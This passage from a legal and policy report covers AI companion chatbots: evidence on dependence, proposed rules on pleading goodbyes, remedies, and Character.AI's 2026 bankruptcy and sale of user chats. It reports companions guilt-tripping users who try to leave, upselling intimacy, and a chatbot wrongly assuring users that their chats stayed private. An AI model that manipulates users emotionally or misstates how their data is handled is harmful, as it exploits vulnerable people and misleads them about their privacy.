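| Guilt at parting | EU consumer law, especially when a user tries to cancel | Showing that staying in a chat is a transactional decision |
| Declared love | AI Act's rule on exploiting children | Many adults choose a romantic companion |
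| Paywalled intimacy | EU consumer law or the FTC's unfairness test | The operator will call it an ordinary upgrade offer |

### Evidence on dependence and comfort

Whichever law applies, an enforcer who alleges dependence has to link months of use to harm. The main trial, by OpenAI and MIT, lasted four weeks and had nearly 1,000 participants. Those who spent more time each day with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) presents this as a sign that chatbots can worsen loneliness.

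The trial doesn't show that heavy use of a companion chatbot makes people lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and everyone used ChatGPT, which isn't designed as a companion.

The evidence of benefit is stronger on causation but covers a shorter period. In another Harvard study led by De Freitas, adults who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week felt less lonely, and a session reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did. The study shows short-term relief, but it was too short to show whether the same people would see less of their friends after a year, which is what the woman in Brussels alleges.

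Operators will also cite the Stanford survey of students who used Replika, in which 3% (about 30 people) credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but a court would be wrong to dismiss these reports when it would take a single death seriously.

A much more useful trial would keep the companion and change only how it responds when users leave. For three months, researchers could have it say a plain goodbye to half of a group of consenting users and plead as usual with the other half, then compare the two groups' sleep, late-night use, spending and time with friends. If the groups did not differ, the case against pleading would be weak.

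Operators could run this test cheaply, and some may already have done something similar, since app companies routinely try out features on random groups of users. Plaintiffs and regulators should therefore request any experiments on how conversations end, the instructions given to the model, and the measure of success used in training it. A memo showing that a company removed the pleas, saw late-night use fall and put them back would be stronger evidence in court than all the published studies, because it would help prove the aim, the effect and the company's knowledge.

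### Could a ban catch kindness?

The opposing case starts with the fact that everybody uses emotion to persuade. A friend says "stay for one more drink", and a television series ends each episode on a cliffhanger, much like a chatbot's "one more thing" reply. Some users deliberately choose a possessive or clingy character, as readers choose tragic novels. An authority that punishes the character's lines comes close to deciding which feelings adults may enjoy. In the United States, the operator would also raise the First Amendment.

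A badly written ban could also harm users. If a user ends a conversation about suicide by typing "goodbye", the best reply may well be "Please don't go yet. Stay with me while you call someone." This reply puts pressure on the user to respond, and a rule against prolonging a conversation after a goodbye would forbid it.

The EU tests mostly avoid this problem because they depend on harm. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which falls outside the ban because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The same reasoning would protect the crisis reply, but not an operator whose companion begs a tired woman to stay up and gives only a made-up need as the reason.

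Leo's pleas are less like a friend's than they seem. A friend who wants you to stay for another drink also has to get up in the morning, and will usually stop asking if you look exhausted. Leo can make the same plea to a million people every night, and his operator has records showing which of them are losing sleep. An operator that sees this and leaves the pleas in place has a much weaker argument that they are just part of a story.

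Legislators could address most of the problem with a narrow rule. Once a user says she is leaving, the companion would be allowed to say goodbye or raise a concern about her safety, but not to claim to suffer, withhold something she wants to know, or try to sell her anything. Adults could turn on a clingy character if they wanted one, and turn it off without having to ask the character.

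## Securing a remedy that lasts: settlements, product changes and the Character.AI bankruptcy

An enforcement agency that wins a case against a companion chatbot company still has to make the result last. The company can appeal a fine for years or reverse product changes that no court ordered. It can also file for bankruptcy, as Character Technologies did in October 2026 while several states were still pursuing it.

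### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Speed | Cost to the enforcer | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Immediate, for Replika in Italy | Low, with no trial | Ended in under five months, on conditions |
| Fine | 26 months after Replika's suspension | Moderate | A single payment, still under appeal |
| Damages | More than four years for Iruda's users | High, since every claimant needs proof | Final, but the product need not change |
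| Injunction | Months if preliminary, years if final | High, except under simple licensing laws | Lasts until a court lifts it |
| Settlement | About 15 months in *Garcia* | Lower than a trial | Depends on the terms, which are often secret |
| Model deletion | No companion case yet | High if the operator resists | Permanent for that model, but the operator can train another |

A suspension works quickly because the operator loses revenue every day until it satisfies the regulator. Its lasting effect depends on what the regulator requires before lifting it. In Replika's case, the Garante asked for an age gate, and the operator added one.

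An injunction is the most durable of the six remedies, because disobeying it is a separate wrong that a state can easily prove. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have asked for injunctions against Character Technologies, but neither appears to have obtained one before the company went bankrupt.

The families' January 2026 settlements with Character Technologies are private contracts, so only the parties can read or enforce them. A state can instead file its settlement in court as a consent judgment, which a judge can enforce like an injunction. The settlement should also bind any later owner of the product, because a buyer could otherwise argue that it never agreed to the terms.

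### Deleting the model as well as the data

Deleting a user's intimate conversations does not remove what a model learned from training on them, and people can sometimes extract fragments of the originals from the model. Regulators have therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models too. The FTC did this in 2019 in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy rely on two later orders, according to Jones.

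The earlier of the two concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition by default for most users while implying that they had a choice. The FTC also alleged that the company had used some of their photos to develop technology that it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under the 2021 order, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. It paid no fine. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and said it had already released a new model that used no Ever data, so the order affected it less than it would have a year earlier.

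The 2022 order concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. Hundreds of users had registered as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models built with it.

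Kurbo is the better precedent for companion chatbots, because Kentucky makes similar allegations about Character Technologies and children under 13. Jones points out that the company acknowledges in its training disclosure that it trains on users' interactions.

Both orders were settlements, however, so no court has decided how far the FTC can go when a company resists. Everalbum and Kurbo could also separate the affected models from the rest of their business. That would be harder for a companion operator, which may train every model on a mixture of users' chats. About a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts belong to registered minors. If the company drew its training chats evenly from all accounts, an order covering any model trained even partly on minors' data would require it to destroy all its models.

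A court could limit the damage by letting the operator start again from a clean version of its model. Many operators take someone else's general model and adjust it with their own users' chats. Such an operator would have to discard the adjusted version and repeat the last stage of training without the unlawful data, which might take weeks but not force the business to close. To do that, it would need records of which data went into which model. According to the states' filings, Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it had such records, including the consents that applied to the data.

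### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. This is the largest product change by any companion operator so far, and nobody had ordered the company to make it. The Kentucky Attorney General dates the change itself to 24 November.

The announcement followed three new lawsuits and questions from the FTC in September, and from Australia on 16 October. The day before the announcement, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited press reports and regulators' questions as reasons for the change, which suggests the combined pressure worked, but nobody outside the company can tell which part mattered most.

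During the transition, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit. It said it would estimate users' ages with its own model and outside tools, including some from the identity company Persona. A child who had registered as an adult would therefore lose access only if the system detected the false age, and researchers for *60 Minutes* later gained access by giving one. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, a guided form of interactive fiction.

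The company called these steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella, which was fair because Meta and OpenAI still let teenagers chat. But the states objected that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer of the platform could reverse them, as the Illinois Attorney General explained.

A buyer might have a financial reason to reverse the product changes. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Kentucky's January 2026 complaint. By October it had 12 million, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Some of that decline probably comes from the teenagers who left. The laws that take effect in 2027 will make reversal harder in states such as California and New York, but most states have no such law.

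A year after the company stopped minors from chatting, it still held more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to them, along with their old conversations. Those records became one of the main points of dispute in the bankruptcy.

### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It told the court that development costs and potential liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement" had left it unable to generate enough cash for its business in its present form. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

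Character.AI still had about $59.4 million in cash, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026), which covers the court papers for the advertising news site PPC Land. Insurers were also reimbursing it for some legal settlements, so the settlements may have cost it little. Its monthly losses alone would have used up the cash in about seven months.

The lawsuits did more damage by deterring buyers. The company's investment banker stated in a court declaration that an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors from August 2025 and received one unusable proposal. He said those approached had consistently replied that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great (Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). The banker had reason to stress how little interest there was, because he was trying to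 persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough. The company also spent far more than it earned, which would have made it hard to sell even without the lawsuits.

### What Disney bought

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. The licence covers the code behind the training, safety and serving systems, plus nine patents, but not the app, the brand, the chats or the finished models. It is non-exclusive, so the company could sell the rest to somebody else.

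Disney also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. It expected to spend about $180 million on their pay and retention over three years, according to Rijo's *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (2026). That money goes directly to the employees. Creditors, including injured families, can claim only against the company's own assets, known as the estate, and Disney is paying the estate about $20 million.

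Google's 2024 licence deal was similar. Google rehired the founders, and much of the $2.7 billion reportedly went to buying out shareholders. The company had therefore lost its most valuable parts twice before its creditors reached a bankruptcy court.

Disney was the "stalking horse", an opening bidder whose offer sets the floor for an auction in exchange for a fee if somebody outbids it. The states argued that the bidding rules protected Disney too much. A rival had to bid at least $21.7 million, even though Character.AI would keep the $5.5 million Disney had already paid, whoever won. According to Rijo's *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026), a rival bid of $15.2 million would have left the estate no worse off, because $15.2 million plus $5.5 million, less Disney's $700,000 fee, comes to $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October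 that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

### The auction of the platform

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the assets Disney had not taken. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. It would receive a $350,000 fee if it lost. Hong reported that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy.

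Forty-two attorneys general objected on 20 November. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Their objections, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), included the following:

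- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.
- It could pass the data to another company without telling users, the states or the court.
- The company had told bidders about safety failures that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users.
- The only employee the buyer had to hire was the company's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it.

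In October the states had also listed nine conditions for any sale. The company's standard contract for buyers included none of them and transferred the assets "as is", according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Under the contract, an investigation by an attorney general also did not qualify as a serious problem with the assets, so a buyer could not withdraw because of one.

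Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). The company values the whole bid at more than $32 million, including non-cash consideration. Faisal identifies the owner of Smirks and Pangs as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder, at $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration.

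The terms had also improved for children. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company promised that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. It argued that the other chats had to move with the platform so that users could keep their characters and histories. This is reasonable, since many adults would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for years.

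Minors' data may still reach the buyer in three ways. Someone who was 16 in 2023 is now an adult, so the buyer could receive conversations they had as a child. The states had asked the court to exclude chats that users wrote as minors, not only the accounts of people who are minors today. Children who registered with a false birth year may count as adults. The bid also includes the AI models, and the company has not said that it will remove or retrain those that learned from minors' chats.

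No sale is final yet. Shannon is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to close them around 31 December. Several state companion chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### When a privacy policy binds a buyer

US bankruptcy law protects customer data mainly by holding a company to its own promises. If the company's privacy policy on the day it filed for bankruptcy barred it from transferring personal information to unaffiliated companies, it can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. Before approving the sale, the court must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on how the sale would affect privacy, and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

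A company that promised users little therefore has an advantage. Character Technologies argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states quote the same policy's statement that the company did not "sell personal information for monetary consideration". The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

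Character.AI's chatbots promised users more privacy than the company's privacy policy did. When a user asked whether conversations would stay private, a chatbot answered that they would not be shared "without your explicit permission", according to the US Trustee's filing. The company's disclaimers are a weak defense, because a question about how the service handles data is not part of the fiction. However, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's assurance can count as a company's privacy policy.

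At first Shannon only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. He later ordered that one be appointed, according to the North Carolina attorney general's account in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November, 13 days before the auction. An ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

The genetic testing company 23andMe offers the closest comparison. In *23andMe Holding Co., et al* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had to decide which version of the company's privacy policy governed and whether state genetic privacy laws blocked the sale of its customers' data. The court approved a sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder without requiring every customer to opt in, but the buyer had agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Character.AI's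 users need the same commitments in the court's sale order, because a promise in a press release does not bind the buyer.

### Selling the platform without its past

A company in Chapter 11 can ask to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. If the court approves the sale, the buyer takes the assets and the creditors' claims move to the sale proceeds. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked for this protection to the fullest extent the law allows.

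Outside bankruptcy, a buyer had to worry that injured families would pursue it as the company's successor. A bankruptcy sale "free and clear" of claims may reduce that risk, which helps to explain why a platform that 28 parties had declined drew competing bids in December. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that such a sale could cut off workers' discrimination claims against an airline's buyer. It would probably also cut off claims over past injuries from a chatbot.

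The protection does not cover what the buyer does after the sale, so a child whom the chatbot injures in February 2027 could sue the new owner. People who never received proper notice of the sale may also keep their claims. In 2016 another federal appeals court let some drivers sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known of the defect but had not properly notified them of its bankruptcy sale.

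Notice could matter a great deal because a parent may not know that a child ever used Character.AI. The states asked for a plain-language notice to be sent to injury claimants and posted on the platform. The company published the court-approved notice on its blog on 5 November. It is written for lawyers, and most objections were due 13 days later.

Rijo's *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026) lists the terms Disney sought besides a clean licence. Its proposed sale order included an injunction against claims by litigants and government authorities, and released Disney and the staff it had hired from liability for almost everything since "the beginning of time". The states also objected to releases that Character.AI had granted to Disney and to its own former chief executive before filing for bankruptcy.

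A company can normally give up only its own claims. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the holders of those claims consent. But some claims that look like a family's own may legally belong to the bankruptcy estate. In *In re Emoral* (2014), people who blamed a chemical maker for their injuries tried to sue the buyer of its business, arguing that the buyer was a mere continuation of the old company. The appeals court covering Delaware barred that claim because it was common to all creditors and so belonged to the estate, which had already released it.

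Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had dominated the company until it was their alter ego. A court might treat that theory in the same way. A claim that a founder personally made a dangerous design decision is safer because it belongs to the injured person.

### Why states can keep suing

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, including families' injury suits, to stop creditors from racing each other to the assets. Families can file a claim in the bankruptcy by the court's deadline or ask the judge to let their case resume. A bankruptcy judge cannot try a disputed injury or death claim, which has to go to a federal district court.

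The pause on lawsuits in bankruptcy does not stop a government from enforcing public safety or consumer protection laws. Otherwise, a company could file for bankruptcy and keep breaking the law. The state must collect any penalty alongside the other creditors, because early payment would come at their expense. A company that keeps operating in bankruptcy must also obey state law.

This exception let Kentucky and Pennsylvania continue their cases but gave neither state a veto over the sale. The attorneys general had to object like any other party, and Shannon had already rejected their complaints about the bidding rules.

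### What is left for injured people

Creditors are paid in a set order. Lenders with security over particular assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' and bankers' fees. Several groups that Congress favoured come next, such as employees owed recent wages, up to a limit. People who prepaid for consumer services they never received may also be in this tier, for up to $3,800 each, so a subscriber's refund could be paid before compensation for a child's death. Congress gave a similar priority to people hurt by drunk drivers but not to people hurt by defective products.

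Injury claimants usually rank with suppliers as general unsecured creditors, and shareholders rank below all creditors. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, where a trustee sells the company's assets, penalties rank below injury and supplier claims. Chapter 11 has no such automatic rule. But a creditor who votes against a Chapter 11 plan must receive at least as much as in a liquidation, so families can argue that they should be paid before the states collect penalties.

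The estate would have roughly $73 million to $76 million left on 31 December if the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month until then. This estimate starts with the $59.4 million in cash. Smirks and Pangs would add $24.7 million and Disney $12.5 million, the part of its $20 million it had not paid before the filing, for a total of $96.6 million before the losses. The losses may have fallen since most of the staff left, though bankruptcy lawyers are expensive.

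The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debt above $50 million. The table uses the lower estimate of $73 million, subtracts an assumed $10 million for professional fees and winding up, and assumes that no creditor has security or priority. The figure for "new injury awards" is invented and represents claims that the company's estimate may not include.

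| Debts | New injury awards | Paid per dollar owed | Left for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | None | $1.00 | $13 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $0.63 | Nothing |
| $100 million | None | $0.63 | Nothing |
| $100 million | $50 million | $0.42 | Nothing |

Even in the best case, the $13 million left over would cover less than a quarter of the $56.7 million maximum penalty estimated for Kentucky. A large penalty could also reduce what the families receive. If Kentucky's maximum ranked equally with $50 million of other debts, every creditor would get 59 cents on the dollar instead of full payment.

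States can avoid this by agreeing to collect only after injured people have received their share. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission did something similar in 2024, when it let customers of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX be paid first.

### What to do before an operator fails

Kentucky sued nine months before Character.AI's bankruptcy, which left enough time to seek a preliminary injunction. The best injunction would have held the company to its own recent promises. An order to maintain its ban on open-ended chat for minors would have placed little burden on the company, which claimed to be doing so already, and would have made it difficult for a buyer to argue that the ban was optional.

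Families who settle with an operator that is losing money should ask for immediate payment, not instalments. A bankruptcy estate can sometimes reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing and use them for all creditors. For Character Technologies, that period began on 14 July 2026. Money paid directly by an insurer is usually safer.

Insurance may therefore be worth more than the operator's own assets. In federal court, a defendant must disclose any policy that might cover a judgment, even if the plaintiff doesn't ask. Lawyers should check whether defence costs reduce the amount available as the case continues, and whether several families have to share one limit. Policies often exclude penalties, so insurance helps families more than states. Coverage for newer injuries may be narrower, because in January 2026 the US insurance industry's standard-form publisher introduced generative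 AI exclusions that insurers can add to business liability policies.

The founders and Google are not bankrupt, so plaintiffs can usually pursue them while their cases against the company are paused. The estate may have its own claims over the Google deal, but it would have to show that the payments to shareholders left the company insolvent or short of capital, and an exemption for payments in exchange for shares might defeat those claims. The August 2024 deal falls about ten weeks outside federal bankruptcy law's two-year lookback period, but state law commonly allows four years. Creditors should still examine the deal before the estate gives up claims against anyone connected with it.

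Operators should delete minors' chats long before a sale, but some of those chats are the best evidence a family has. Character Technologies could not simply erase the conversations of children whose parents were suing it. A court can resolve this conflict by moving minors' records to an independent custodian. The custodian would give families their own child's transcript on request and destroy the rest after a fixed period.

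Creditors may object that deletion destroys something valuable. The same problem arose in 2000, when the toy retailer Toysmart, which Disney had controlled, tried to sell customer data that included information about children. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have Toysmart destroy the data. In the Character.AI auction, the price rose from $10 million to $24.7 million in cash even though the final terms left out minors' accounts, which suggests that excluding them cost creditors little.
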